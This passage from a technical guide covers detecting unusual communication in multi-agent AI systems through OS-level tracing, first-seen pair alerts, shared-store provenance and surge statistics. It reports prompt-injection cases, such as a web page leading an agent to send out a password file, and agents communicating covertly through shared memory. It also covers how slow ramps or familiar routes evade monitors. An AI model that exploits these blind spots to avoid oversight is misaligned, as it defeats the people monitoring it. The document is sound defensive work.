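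The planner must also assign the number before anything can drop the message. The Flight Recorder's counter numbers only the events that reach the recorder, so an event that never arrives leaves no gap. If SWE-agent had numbered its entries as it saved them, the numbering would have had no gaps despite the 37 missing calls.

A missing final message leaves no gap either, because no later number follows it. The planner can solve this by reporting its latest number every minute, even when it has sent nothing new. After a restart, it should continue the old series or start a new one that states where the old one ended. Otherwise a message numbered 1 could be the start of a new series or an old message that someone has resent. A retry should keep its original number so that the receiver doesn't pay twice.

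If the planner signs the sequence number along with the text, nobody can pass off an old "approved" message as a new one. But sequence numbers don't help if the sender deliberately sends an unnumbered message through another channel.

### Recording from the operating system

The operating system can record an agent's activity without the agent's cooperation. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system, to record when an agent starts a program, opens a file or makes a connection. These records cover activity that the harness's trace may lack, such as the child processes and newly written scripts that *Agent-Warden* (2026) warns about.

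Ordinary system monitors can detect that an agent contacted its model, but encryption hides what they exchanged. AgentSight reads the text inside the agent's program, just before the encryption library encrypts it or just after it decrypts it. It then links each model reply to later actions by checking whether the agent's process, or one that it started, carried out the action, whether the action followed within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the same file names or commands appear in both.

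On three coding tasks, AgentSight increased running time by an average of 2.9%. In one trial, it recorded how a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent to send a password file to an outside server. In another, it monitored six cooperating coding agents and recorded 3,153 events, which showed that some agents were delaying each other by locking shared files. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how many events or links AgentSight missed, so these trials do not show how complete its record is.

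Delayed actions are a particular problem. An agent can schedule a program to run an hour after the agent has finished, and the system's scheduler, not the agent, then starts it. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) infer from AgentSight's design that it would miss the connection between the agent and the program, because the program is outside the agent's family of processes and starts too late. They leave a direct comparison for future work.

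AgentLoupe, their alternative, labels each interaction with a model and attaches the label to any file the agent then writes. Another process that opens the file picks up the label. In one test, a coding agent wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, and a later session read the instruction and carried it out. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. The same method could show that the five-role firm's payments agent had read a note from the researcher, even if neither harness logged an exchange.

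AgentLoupe increased running time by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues support it with two case studies, but they haven't measured how often it misses a link or creates a false one. It can cut off very long messages, though it marks them as incomplete. It recognises model traffic by markers typical of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would probably need extra rules to recognise messages that agents send each other directly.

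Both tools also need the right hook for each encryption library. Without it, they can still detect an agent's connections and files, but not the text of its messages. Someone with full control of the machine can also switch the monitoring off, so the firm should send the events to another machine as they occur and raise an alert if they stop arriving while the agent is still calling its model.

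## Detecting agent pairs and channels that have not been seen before

Once the harness, the broker and the operating system have recorded an exchange, a program can check whether the two agents have communicated before. It takes the sender, receiver, channel and time from each record and builds the communication graph, with a separate arrow for each combination of sender, receiver and channel. For each arrow, it stores the times of the first and latest exchanges and the number of exchanges. Checking a new record takes one lookup. If the arrow is missing, the program adds it and raises a first-seen alert.

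On the first day, the program has no record of any agent pair or channel, so it would flag every one as new. Its alerts are useful only once it has a definition of normal communication, which the firm can write itself or have the program learn from past records.

### Permitted pairs and learned baselines

A declared list contains the pairs the firm permits, which for the five-role firm are the six routes in the system's design. A learned baseline contains the pairs seen during a training period, such as September. Suppose the firm changes its workflow in October so that the coder can ask the researcher for a supplier's technical documentation. The two methods would treat October's messages as follows.

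| Message in October | Declared list | Baseline from September |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Planner to coder, a daily exchange | No alert | No alert |
| Researcher to payments, for the first time | Alert | Alert |
| Coder to researcher, after the firm adds the pair to its list | No alert | Alert |
| Coder to researcher, if nobody updates the list | Alert | Alert |
| Planner to payments, if the firm paid nobody in September | No alert | Alert |
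| Researcher to payments, if it also happened unnoticed in September | Alert | No alert |

The baseline can't distinguish the coder's harmless question from the researcher's dangerous message, because both pairs are new. The list can, but only if whoever changes the workflow also updates the list. Storing the list in the same configuration file as the workflow makes the update harder to forget.

Lists of permitted pairs work better for agents that take turns in a fixed cycle than for agents chosen by a central orchestrator. A fixed cycle follows the same path in every run, so any other path is a deviation. He and colleagues point out that an orchestrator chooses agents during the run, and its paths often vary. Its list therefore has to permit more pairs, which also gives a compromised agent more permitted routes.

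A firm can use both methods. An unlisted pair needs immediate attention, while a listed pair that appears for the first time can go into a daily summary. The baseline also shows which listed pairs have never communicated. If a pair has been on the list for six months without a message, the firm can probably remove it.

The training period has to be long enough to include rare but legitimate pairs. If the planner contacts the payments agent about once a month at irregular times, a 30-day training period has a 37% chance of missing the pair. With 90 days, the chance falls to 5%. A rolling 30-day baseline would repeatedly drop the pair and trigger the same alert again.

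### Misuse during the training period

A longer training period also makes the baseline more likely to include misuse. If an injected instruction made the researcher contact the payments agent in September, the program would treat that pair as normal and raise no alert if the researcher did so again.

Intrusion detection researchers can often avoid this problem because they know when the attacks took place. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015) uses login data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a red team (security staff who attack their own network to test it) ran an exercise. The researchers learned normal behaviour from the first day of data, when the red team wasn't active. A firm usually doesn't know which days in its own data were free of attacks.

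Someone should therefore compare the learned pairs with the declared list before the program relies on them. Five roles can form at most 20 pairs, so this is quick, and it would show that the researcher-to-payments pair was not declared. The firm could also train the program in a test environment where the agents read only material that the firm wrote. This would keep out injected instructions, but the program would probably miss pairs that occur only in real work.

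Misuse can also enter the baseline after training. If the program treats a new pair of agents as normal after alerting on it once, and nobody reads that alert, all later messages between those agents can go unnoticed. The program should keep treating the pair as new until someone approves it. To avoid sending many duplicates, it can add later messages to the existing alert.

### Roles and instances

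Both methods depend on what counts as the same agent. Suppose a system starts 1,000 short-lived instances a day and each one contacts two others. If every instance has its own name, the graph gains 2,000 new pairs a day, and nobody could investigate an alert for each. More training wouldn't help, because tomorrow's instances will have new names. If the program groups instances by role, all 2,000 pairs may be planner to coder or coder to reviewer, and there may be no new pairs that day.

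The graph should therefore use roles, while the log keeps the instances. Role names must be stable, because if a lead agent describes each subagent in its own words, "price researcher" and "researcher for prices" become two roles. The harness can prevent this by taking the role from the template it used to start the instance. If roles are too broad, new pairs go undetected. When every agent has the role "worker", the graph contains only worker to worker, and no pair is new after the first message.

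Grouping agents by role hides differences between instances. Planners may contact payments agents, so a planner working for one customer could instruct a payments agent working for another without creating a new pair. If someone hijacks one of six coders and it contacts only the reviewer, it looks like the other five. When the firm lets coders contact the researcher role because one coder needed to, the approval covers every coder.

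Rules that need no history can catch some of these cases. For example, the program can require the sender and receiver to belong to the same workflow, and the sender to have an open task that justifies the contact. The planner's message to the other customer's payments agent would fail the workflow check. The hijacked coder would probably pass both checks, so detecting it would require looking at what it sends.

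The program should also take the role from a verified identity, not from the message text. Otherwise an impostor that calls itself the planner gets all of the planner's permitted pairs.

### Scoring new pairs by likelihood

In a larger system, even grouping agents by role may leave too many harmless new pairs. Sixty roles can form 3,540 ordered pairs, and nobody is likely to keep a perfect list of the permitted ones.

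First-seen alerts can accumulate quickly in computer networks. Sanna Passino, Turcotte and Heard (2020), in *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation*, examined which users logged in to which machines at Los Alamos. After 56 days of training data, the test period of about 25 days contained 11,418 new pairs of user and machine, or roughly 450 a day.

New connections are still worth watching because a compromised computer tends to form many of them, as Metelli and Heard note in *Modelling new edge formation in a computer network through Bayesian variable selection*. But legitimate activity also creates new connections, and Metelli reports in *New edge activity and anomaly detection in a large computer network* that their number varies considerably between machines.

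A simple improvement is to allow for differences in how often agents make and receive new connections. The patent *Using new edges for anomaly detection in computer networks* describes baselines for how often each machine does so, with an alert when a new connection deviates too far from them. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* focuses in particular on new connections to computers that rarely receive any. If a payments agent gets a new sender once a year and a documentation agent gets one every day, a new sender is more surprising for the payments agent.

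Poisson factorisation goes further and estimates the chance of each individual pair. The model gives every sender and every receiver a set of numbers called factors. It multiplies each of the sender's factors by the matching factor of the receiver and adds the products to get *r*, the expected number of contacts. Under a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, the chance of no contact is exp(−*r*). The chance of at least one contact is therefore

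P(link) = 1 − exp(−*r*)

Here is an invented example with two factors, which could stand for building work and payments.

| New pair | Sender's factors | Receiver's factors | *r* | Chance of a link |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Coder to researcher | 1.0 and 0 | 0.7 and 0.1 | 1.0 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.7 | About 50% |
| Researcher to payments | 0.5 and 0.01 | 0.02 and 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.02 | About 2% |

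Both pairs are new, but the model rated the coder's question as likely and the researcher's message as unlikely. The software estimates the factors from the pairs in the training data, much as an online shop recommends products that similar customers bought. If coders and reviewers usually contact the same agents, and reviewers often contact the researcher, the model will rate messages from coders to the researcher as likely too. Sanna Passino and colleagues used 20 factors. That is far more than anyone could estimate from a firm with five roles, so a firm that small is better off with a list.

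A new agent has no past contacts from which to estimate its factors. Sanna Passino and colleagues solve this by adding terms to *r* for known groups, such as managers who connect to machines in a research laboratory. For agents, the groups could be roles, teams and customers. The researchers measured the benefit by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a real link above a pair that never occurred. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

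For new links between users and the machines they logged in from, group information raised the AUC from 0.898 to 0.953. For links involving new users, it raised the AUC from 0.734 to 0.931. Group information made almost no difference for new links between users and the machines they logged in to. A few popular machines received most of those logins, so popularity alone predicted them fairly well.

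A method that predicts familiar links well can still predict new ones badly. Non-negative matrix factorisation, a related technique, had an AUC of 0.940 for all links to destination machines but 0.617 for new ones. A firm considering a detector for new agent pairs should ask for its results on new pairs alone.

### Finding compromised accounts

A model that predicts ordinary links well may still miss intruders. Turcotte, Moore and colleagues tested this in *Poisson Factorization for Peer-Based Anomaly Detection*, using 91 accounts that the Los Alamos red team compromised during a month-long exercise. They ranked the roughly 9,200 users in the login data by how surprising each user's activity was. The table shows how many compromised accounts appeared at the top of each ranking.

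| Users at the top of the ranking | Ranked by machines logged in to | Ranked by programs run | Ranked by both |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| 100 | 25 | 4 | 22 |

Finding 25 compromised accounts among 100 users is a big improvement over random selection, which would find about one. But a security team that investigated all 100 users would still have missed 66 of the 91 compromised accounts. Adding the programs made the ranking worse, because the average gave equal weight to a much weaker signal. The researchers also removed users and machines that appeared only in the test month, so the results don't cover newcomers, which many agent systems create every day.

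Turcotte and colleagues gave each user one score by combining the probabilities of that user's separate activities with Fisher's method, a standard formula that assumes the activities are independent. Two independent new links with probabilities of 2% each give a combined value of about 0.35%. Assuming independence is risky for agents, because one workflow change can create several new pairs at once and make an ordinary update look extremely suspicious. A firm could group new pairs that appear right after a deployment and review them together.

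Other studies of Los Alamos data have had similar results. *Multi-Dimensional Anomalous Entity Detection via Poisson Tensor Factorization* reports that modelling several dimensions of the logins together improved detection of red-team events. An equivalent for agents would score the sender, receiver and channel together. In *On Bayesian new edge prediction and anomaly detection in computer networks*, Metelli and Heard (2019) combined a model of the existing network with a model of likely new links, and identified some of the machines known to be compromised.

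The model may score a pair as likely even though the firm has forbidden it. If the planner, coder and reviewer have all contacted the payments agent, the model might score the researcher as likely to contact it too. So the program should raise an alert for any pair the firm has explicitly forbidden, whatever its score, and rank the rest by likelihood.

### Attacks that use familiar pairs

An attacker may be able to use only familiar pairs. For example, a web page could mislead the researcher into sending the planner false bank details, which the planner could then pass to the payments agent. Both pairs are permitted and familiar, so the program has to examine the whole path to detect the attack.

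*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar problem in detecting lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one machine to another inside a company's network. The study used 15 months of logins at Dropbox, about 3.5 million after filtering out routine automation and records that didn't reflect real access. Alerting on every connection that hadn't occurred recently would have produced over 1,600 alerts a month.

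Hopper looks for paths that include a switch to someone else's credentials and reach a machine that the original user hadn't accessed in the previous 30 days. If the logs don't show clearly whether a switch took place, Hopper scores how rare each path is and raises alerts only for the most unusual paths. Ho and colleagues compared Hopper with an earlier detector that flags rare logins.

| Detector | Attacks found, out of 327 | False alarms in 13 months |
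| :- | :- | :- |
| Hopper | 309 | 3,560 |
| Rare-login detector, set to raise about as many false alarms | 156 | 3,556 |
| Rare-login detector, set to find as many attacks | 309 | 27,927 |

Hopper raised an average of nine false alarms a day. The attacks were all simulated except for one red-team exercise, whose path Hopper ranked as the most suspicious of that day. In 82 of the simulations, the intruder used only connections that legitimate users had made before. Hopper detected 75 of these attacks. A first-seen alert would have detected none of them if its baseline included the earlier logins.

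Hopper had to infer which logins formed a path. For each login, it searched the previous 24 hours for logins into its source machine, then repeated the search for each login it found. The number of possible paths can grow exponentially with each step, but most Dropbox employees logged in to their target machines directly, which kept paths short. Building the paths for the whole data set took about 35 minutes of processor time. Wrong inferences contributed to 19% of the false alarms from clear credential switches and over 49% of those from scored paths. Agent records that list their parent events would make much of this inference unnecessary.

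The two properties don't transfer directly to agents, though. In the five-role firm, the researcher finds a supplier, the planner chooses it and the payments agent pays, so the path from researcher to payments through the planner is normal. An alert on that path would fire for every legitimate subscription. The firm would need a narrower rule, such as requiring each payment to match a supplier, bank account and price that someone approved.

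Hopper also depends on correct identity data. Nine of the 18 attacks it missed involved machines with the wrong type or owner in the records, and it would have found all nine if the records had been correct. Hopper also ignores single logins from users or machines less than a week old. That exemption would cover every agent instance that lives for minutes, so a firm should base any such exemption on the age of the role.

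All these results come from people and machines logging in to computers, not from agents. A fixed sequence of agents may produce fewer new pairs than Dropbox's employees did, while an orchestrator that picks new agents to work with in every run may produce more. Before turning on first-seen alerts, a firm can run the program over last month's log and count the alerts it would have received.

### New declared channels

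Two agents that communicate every day can also start to use a different channel. Suppose the planner normally instructs the coder through the broker's topic "build" but starts using email instead. The pair is familiar, but the broker doesn't check or log the emails. The graph has a separate arrow for each channel, so the switch to email shows up as a new arrow.

A new declared channel appears in the system's configuration as a network endpoint, queue, tool or protocol. The program can compare the configuration with an earlier copy every few minutes and report the new channel, often before any agent uses it. A new tool can be a channel even if it isn't meant for communication. If the researcher and the payments agent both get access to the same calendar, each can leave text there for the other.

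Channel names need grouping, just as instances do. Some brokers create a temporary queue for every reply and give it a random name such as "reply-8f3a". Unless the program ignores the random part, each of these queues will look like a new channel.

A firm can check its coverage against the seven channels in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026). They are the final output to the user, messages between agents, the arguments an agent gives to a tool, the tool's results, shared memory, visible reasoning and logs, and files or other work products. A message broker's log may cover only messages between agents. Logs are easy to overlook as a channel, but if the payments agent can read the researcher's log, the researcher can send it text through that log.

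### Shared stores that nobody declared as channels

Agents can also exchange information through a store that nobody set up for communication. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes an experiment, run after the OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which four agents had a scratch store that was not presented to them as shared. The agents found and used each other's results within 20 steps.

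Agents that pass information through a shared store may not have meant to communicate. In one condition, agents running GPT-6 Astra wrote to the store in all 50 trials where other agents could see it and in all 50 where it was private. A detector should therefore check whether one agent read what another had written, regardless of what the writer intended.

Agents that seem isolated may still be able to communicate. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examines public set-ups for evaluating agents, including one that runs them in separate Docker containers (isolated software environments). On Docker's default network, the researchers used the agents' ordinary execution tools to pass three test markers between containers without a shared folder. They supplied the other container's address, so the test showed that the route was open but not that an agent would find it. In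 another set-up, separate attempts at the same task shared a workspace where one could overwrite another's files.

To detect communication through a store, a program can link each reader to the writer in four steps:

1. When an agent writes an object, such as a file, database row or cache entry, record the object's name and version, along with the agent's instance and role and the time.
2. When an agent reads an object, look up who wrote that version.
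3. If the writer was another agent, add an arrow from the writer to the reader, with the store as the channel.
4. Check this arrow against the permitted pairs and the baseline, and raise an alert if the pair shouldn't exist.

If the payments agent opens a file that the researcher saved, the program adds an arrow from researcher to payments and raises an alert. It should store the file's version and hash with the alert so that an investigator can find the exact text.

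Edits and copies complicate the second step. If the planner adds a line to the researcher's file, the new version contains text from both agents, so the program should list both as writers. If a script copies the file, the copy should keep the original list of writers, because otherwise it would appear to come only from whoever ran the script. File names can also contain information, so listing a folder's contents should count as reading the names.

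The lookups use few resources. Each write needs one update, and each read needs one lookup plus a check for every writer on the list. At an assumed 200 bytes per entry, a million objects would take about 200 megabytes. Logging every read uses more, since agents may open thousands of files while they build or test software.

Tracing influence beyond the direct reader takes much more work. If an agent reads 50 objects and then writes 50 others, the program usually can't determine which inputs affected which outputs, so it has to allow for 2,500 possible links. Most firms could stop at the direct reader and trace further back only from the agents that can do the most damage.

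### False alarms from caches

Ordinary caches will cause many false alarms. Suppose the coder downloads a software library into a shared cache and the payments agent loads the same library an hour later. The program would report a link from coder to payments, although the coder didn't write any of the library. If all five roles can write to and read from the cache, the program could eventually report all 20 possible pairs.

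Exempting the whole cache would stop the false alarms but leave a channel unmonitored. It is safer to have one service download all the libraries and give the agents read-only access. Every arrow from the cache then starts at that service, so the firm needs to permit only those pairs. The program could also ignore any file whose hash matches the one its publisher lists. If the coder altered the library, the hash would no longer match and the program would raise an alert.

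Neither method works for a cache of search results or agents' notes, because the agents create the contents and no publisher lists a hash for them. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* recommends giving each agent its own store unless the firm intends agents to share one. A shared store should have separate named areas and log who wrote each item.

Long-term memory systems for agents often provide limited support for tracing where an item came from, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). The survey recommends storing each item's source, write time, update history and the context in which agents retrieve it. *MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a shared memory that tracks how items came about and who may access them, and uses this information to filter what an agent can retrieve for its current task. In the five-role firm, such a memory could stop the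 payments agent from reading the researcher's notes, which is better than raising an alert afterwards.

### AWS's guidance on topology changes

AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* advises firms that run agents to track changes to the communication graph, which it calls topology changes, along with message rates, delays and errors for each agent pair. The firm records a baseline during normal operation, and AWS's monitoring service then flags statistical deviations from it.

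To detect new pairs, AWS recommends mapping which agents communicate, partly from the events that A2A requests generate, and alerting when the map departs from the documented trust boundaries. This resembles a check against a declared list. AWS also suggests scheduled log searches for agents that receive instructions from unexpected sources. GuardDuty, its threat-detection service, can report an agent that calls a service it has never accessed.

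The guidance warns that detection without a baseline leads to too many false alarms or missed problems. It doesn't specify how long to train or how to handle misuse during training, and it gives no detection or false-alarm rates. A map built from A2A requests and traces will probably miss the researcher's file on a shared disk, so a firm that follows the guidance would have to use its file logs to add the missing arrows.

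## Detecting surges in delegation and message volume

A first-seen alert does not detect a surge between two agents that already work together. If the planner normally gives the coder 40 tasks an hour and suddenly gives it 400, the alert does not fire because both the pair and the channel are familiar. Detecting the surge requires counting exchanges and setting a threshold above which someone should investigate.

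### What to count

| Count | Faults and attacks that raise it |
| :- | :- |
| Delegations per hour from each sender | A retry bug, or an injected instruction that makes an agent hand out extra work |
| Delegations and messages per hour for each pair | Two agents stuck replying to each other |
| Receivers per sender | An overeager lead agent, or an injected instruction spreading to more agents |
| Depth of the delegation chain | Agents that pass a task on instead of doing it |
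| Repeats of one task within a workflow | A loop, such as a reviewer repeatedly rejecting the same code |
| Refused or failed requests | An agent trying permissions it lacks, an expired password or a broken tool |

Most of these counts also rise on a busy day, so it helps to divide delegations by user requests. If eight requests an hour normally lead to 40 delegations, the ratio is five. It stays at five if 16 requests lead to 80 delegations, but rises to ten if eight requests lead to 80.

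Counting messages and delegations can't detect an attack that needs only one message, such as false bank details sent to the payments agent. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2025) uses measurements such as message frequency and running time to detect repeated steps and exhausted resources. It analyses the text to detect when an agent departs from its role or loses track of the conversation.

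### Loops and runaway delegation

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a live deployment of agents with access to email, files and the chat service Discord. Some agents got into circular conversations that used up resources. Agents also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 public agent projects for loops without an effective limit. Their tool flagged 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Of these, 17 were retries without a limit and 14 were chats between agents that could continue indefinitely. One assistant responded to an empty answer from its model by adding a corrective prompt and calling the model again, so the conversation grew with every retry. The researchers examined code, not systems in operation, so the study doesn't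 show how often such loops run out of control in practice.

Most agent frameworks let developers limit the number of turns, but the limit has to cover the whole loop. If the coder stops after ten turns and the planner then restarts it, the pair can continue forever.

Runaway delegation can also occur in a single chain of agents. *LCM* (2026) describes an agent that gives its entire task to a subagent, which does the same, so no agent does the work. *LCM* prevents this by requiring each nested delegation to cover less than the task above it, and reports no runaway delegation in its tests. A monitoring program can look for the same fault by comparing each task's hash with its parent's, but the hashes won't match if an agent rewords the task.

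Chain depth is harder to disguise. The program calculates it by adding one to the depth of the parent delegation. If every agent delegates to two others, the fifth level has 32 agents and the tenth has 1,024, so a depth alert can fire before the volume becomes alarming.

To choose a depth limit, a firm could start with the depths in its own logs. For comparison, *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang et al., 2026) covers 11.7 million model requests from two weeks on a large agent platform. The median session was one task deep, and the 99th percentile was eight. These depths count follow-up tasks as well as delegations, so delegation chains alone would be shallower.

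To detect loops, the program can count how often the same sender gives the same receiver the same task in one workflow. Some repetition is normal, because the coder and reviewer may need several rounds to fix a fault. But if the reviewer rejects the code three times and the code's hash never changes, the two agents probably aren't making progress. These checks should run on each workflow separately, because a loop that repeats every ten minutes adds only six delegations an hour, which would be hard to see in the total for all workflows.

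### Setting a limit for one hour

Suppose the planner averages 40 delegations an hour. A common rule is to raise an alert when a count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. Under a Poisson model the variance equals the mean, so the limit is 40 + 3√40, or about 59.

The Poisson model assumes that delegations occur independently, but one request often causes several. If an average of eight requests arrive per hour and each leads to exactly five delegations, the mean is still 40, but the variance is 8 × 5² = 200 even if the requests arrive independently.

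The negative binomial model allows for this extra variation. Its variance is

variance = mean + mean²/*k*

where a smaller *k* means burstier counts. With a mean of 40 and *k* = 10, the variance is 200 and the limit is 40 + 3√200, or about 82. An hour with 65 delegations would therefore trigger an alert under the Poisson model but not under the negative binomial.

If the counts follow the negative binomial, the Poisson limit raises an alert in about 10% of normal hours, or 2.5 times a day. The higher limit raises one in about 0.7% of hours, or roughly once every six days. That is still about five times the rate for a normal distribution, because the negative binomial has a longer upper tail.

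Measurements support the expectation that agents' calls come in bursts. Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems*, ran three arrangements of four subagents 500 times each and timed their calls to a model. About 55% of calls came within 50 milliseconds of the previous one when one agent proposed an answer and the others reviewed it simultaneously, compared with none when the agents took turns. In all three arrangements, the gaps between calls were a poor fit for the exponential distribution that a Poisson process would produce, even excluding the bursts. But these were model calls in runs of a minute or two, so a firm still has to estimate the hourly variance from its own logs.

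An upper limit can't detect that delegations have stopped. A lower limit can't either, because three standard deviations below 40 is less than zero. A separate rule should report any hour in which a normally busy agent delegates nothing, since the agent or its recorder may have failed.

### Rises that no single hour reveals

If an injected instruction makes the planner delegate a steady 60 tasks an hour instead of 40, the rate never reaches the limit of 82, even though the planner makes 480 extra delegations a day.

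An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) combines the latest count with earlier ones. With a weight of 0.2, the rule is

new average = 0.2 × latest count + 0.8 × old average

Averaging smooths out much of the random variation, so the limit can be closer to the mean. The standard deviation of the average is √200 × √(0.2/1.8), or about 4.7, so the three-standard-deviation limit is about 54.

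A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the excess over a reference value and never drops below zero. To detect a rise from 40 to 60, a usual choice for the reference is the midpoint, 50:

new sum = max(0, old sum + latest count − 50)

In this example, the program raises an alert when the sum reaches 60. The table shows both methods over six hours, with exactly 60 delegations in each hour.

| Hour | Weighted average, limit about 54 | Cumulative sum, limit 60 |
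| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 44.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 47.2 | 20 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 30 |
| 4 | 51.8 | 40 |
| 5 | 53.4 | 50 |
| 6 | 54.8, alert | 60, alert |

Real counts vary, so an alert may come earlier or later. The next table compares delays and false alarms when an attacker adds 20 delegations an hour to normal traffic. It assumes that hourly counts are independent and follow a negative binomial distribution. The figures for the last two methods are approximate.

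| Method | False alarms in normal traffic | Average delay |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One-hour limit of 59 | 2.5 a day | 2 hours |
| One-hour limit of 82 | One every 6 days | 14 to 15 hours |
| Weighted average, limit 54 | One every 2 to 3 weeks | About 6 hours |
| Cumulative sum, limit 60 | One every 3 to 4 weeks | About 7 hours |

For this attack, both methods with memory are clearly better than the one-hour limit of 82, but they are worse at catching a short burst. A single hour with 100 delegations raises the weighted average only to 52 and the sum to 50, so neither triggers an alert. A firm should therefore combine a high one-hour limit with one of the other two methods. The weighted average is probably easier to explain to whoever receives the alert, while the cumulative sum is easier to tune for a particular size of rise.

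Many agent pairs exchange nothing in most hours, and perhaps neither standard model fits such counts. Abbas, Ali and Shah (2025), in *Exponentially weighted moving average chart using zero-inflated negative binomial distribution*, simulated bursty counts with extra zeros and found that the weighted average again outperformed a limit on single counts. If busy hours tend to follow one another, false alarms will be more frequent than in the table. Replaying a few weeks of old logs would measure the increase.

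### Daily cycles and planned launches

On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. With the same pattern, an average of 40 delegations an hour could combine 68 an hour by day with 12 by night. An alert threshold of 82 an hour would then be crossed on many ordinary afternoons, but a fourfold increase at night, from 12 to 48, would not trigger an alert.

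Separate baselines fix this, but having too many makes the estimates unreliable. If each of the 168 hours in a week had its own baseline, four weeks of logs would provide only four counts for each. Three baselines, for weekday daytime, weekday nights and weekends, are a reasonable start. The firm could also separate tasks that users start from those that start automatically, since the automatic tasks on the platform were spread much more evenly over the day.

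Planned launches need a temporarily higher alert limit. If the firm will start 50 subagents at 14:00 and expects 200 delegations, it can raise the limit to allow for them for two hours. Turning the alert off would hide a launch that went wrong and produced 2,000 delegations. The deployment system should send the notice of the launch, because a hijacked planner could otherwise announce a launch of its own. The firm should also exclude those hours from the baseline.

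### New agents and changed models

A new agent has no history, so its limit has to start with a guess. If other agents in the same role average 40 delegations an hour, the program can count that average as one day of data. If the new agent then averages 60 an hour on its first day, the estimate would be 50, and its own records would gradually outweigh the guess. Until then, fixed caps on subagents, chain depth and spending provide protection without needing a baseline.

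Changing an agent's model can change how often it delegates. *AOS-Bench* (2026) gave several systems a workload of 30 tasks. The system using Opus, an Anthropic model, made 20 delegations, while the one using DeepSeek made none. The arrangement of the agents can also affect the number of model calls. In tests by Lamagna and colleagues, the agents made about 14 model calls per run when they took turns, but 30 when they all messaged each other. After either kind of change, the firm should start a new baseline and keep the old one for comparison.

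### Baselines that follow an attacker

A baseline that updates automatically can rise along with an attack if the volume grows slowly enough. Suppose the program uses the average of the last 30 days and an attacker increases the planner's delegations by 1% a day. Volume doubles in 70 days, but the current count is never more than about 16% above the average. The weighted average crosses its limit only after a rise of about 35%, so it would probably trigger only occasional false alarms.

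A second, fixed baseline would expose the increase. If the firm compares current volume with a reviewed month, the weighted average would cross its limit after about 30 days. Legitimate growth would eventually trigger the same alert. When it does, someone has to check whether user requests grew too, and approve the new baseline only if the growth makes sense.

### Checking thousands of pairs

Suppose a larger firm monitors 1,000 agent pairs, each with the same average and variation as the planner in the example. It makes 24,000 comparisons a day, and a one-hour limit of 82 would produce about 160 false alarms.

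To get only one false alarm a day, the firm must set each limit so that a normal count exceeds it with a probability of 1 in 24,000. This is a version of the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error by the number of tests. Under the negative binomial model, an alert would then require at least 119 delegations in an hour instead of 83, so a one-hour surge to 100 on a single pair would not trigger one.

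The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict when many pairs surge together. For each pair, the program calculates how likely a count at least that high is in normal traffic, then sorts these probabilities from lowest to highest. To keep the expected share of false surges below 10%, it compares the lowest with a threshold of 0.1 × 1/1,000, the second with 0.1 × 2/1,000, and so on. It then raises alerts for every pair up to the last one whose probability is at or below its threshold. When nothing is wrong, the procedure can raise false alarms in up to 10% of hours, or about 2.4 hours a day.

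The usual form of this procedure assumes that the pairs are independent or tend to rise together. It also limits only alerts for surges that are due to chance. A product launch can cause a real but harmless surge, so precision (the share of alerts that point to a real problem) can be much lower than 90%.

An hourly limit works poorly for pairs of agents that rarely exchange messages. If a pair averages one message every ten hours, the Poisson limit is just over one message, so two messages in an hour would trigger an alert. Using daily totals, or combining all of a sender's pairs, gives more useful counts and requires fewer tests.

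### Published alert rules

Few published rules include thresholds. The AWS guidance gives none, and Microsoft's *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection* tells organisations to test their own thresholds on real data. Scarab Project's *Audit Trail*, the documentation for a small agent system, lists rules for spikes in tool use and repeated access denials but gives no thresholds. There appears to be no public data set of hourly delegation counts for agent pairs, so the average of 40 and variance of 200 are only illustrative.

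KQL Search's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which David Alonso published in May 2026, is one rule that does include a number. It searches seven days of logs for conversations that involve at least three agents, more than one user or more than one organisation. Its "chain length" is the number of different agent names, regardless of who delegated to whom. A planner that contacts a coder and a reviewer directly would therefore count as a chain of three. Nearly every workflow in the five-role firm would trigger the rule.

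The only large deployment with a published alert count is at the software company Salesforce. Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang presented it in 2026 (Conference Intel, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*). According to AI Era's summary of the talk, also titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, the system scores how many standard deviations each session is from the normal behaviour of its user, agent and organisation. It reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading the prompts. A simple count of calls worked better than an elaborate score of database query complexity. New agents caused extra alerts for about 14 days.

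Neither summary reports how many of the alerts were real problems or how many attacks the system missed, so the low number of alerts isn't evidence of accuracy. The pilot took 12 to 24 hours to detect anything. A runaway loop could use up a large budget in that time, so limits on turns, depth and spending have to stop it while it is running.

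## Detectors that learn from the communication graph and the messages

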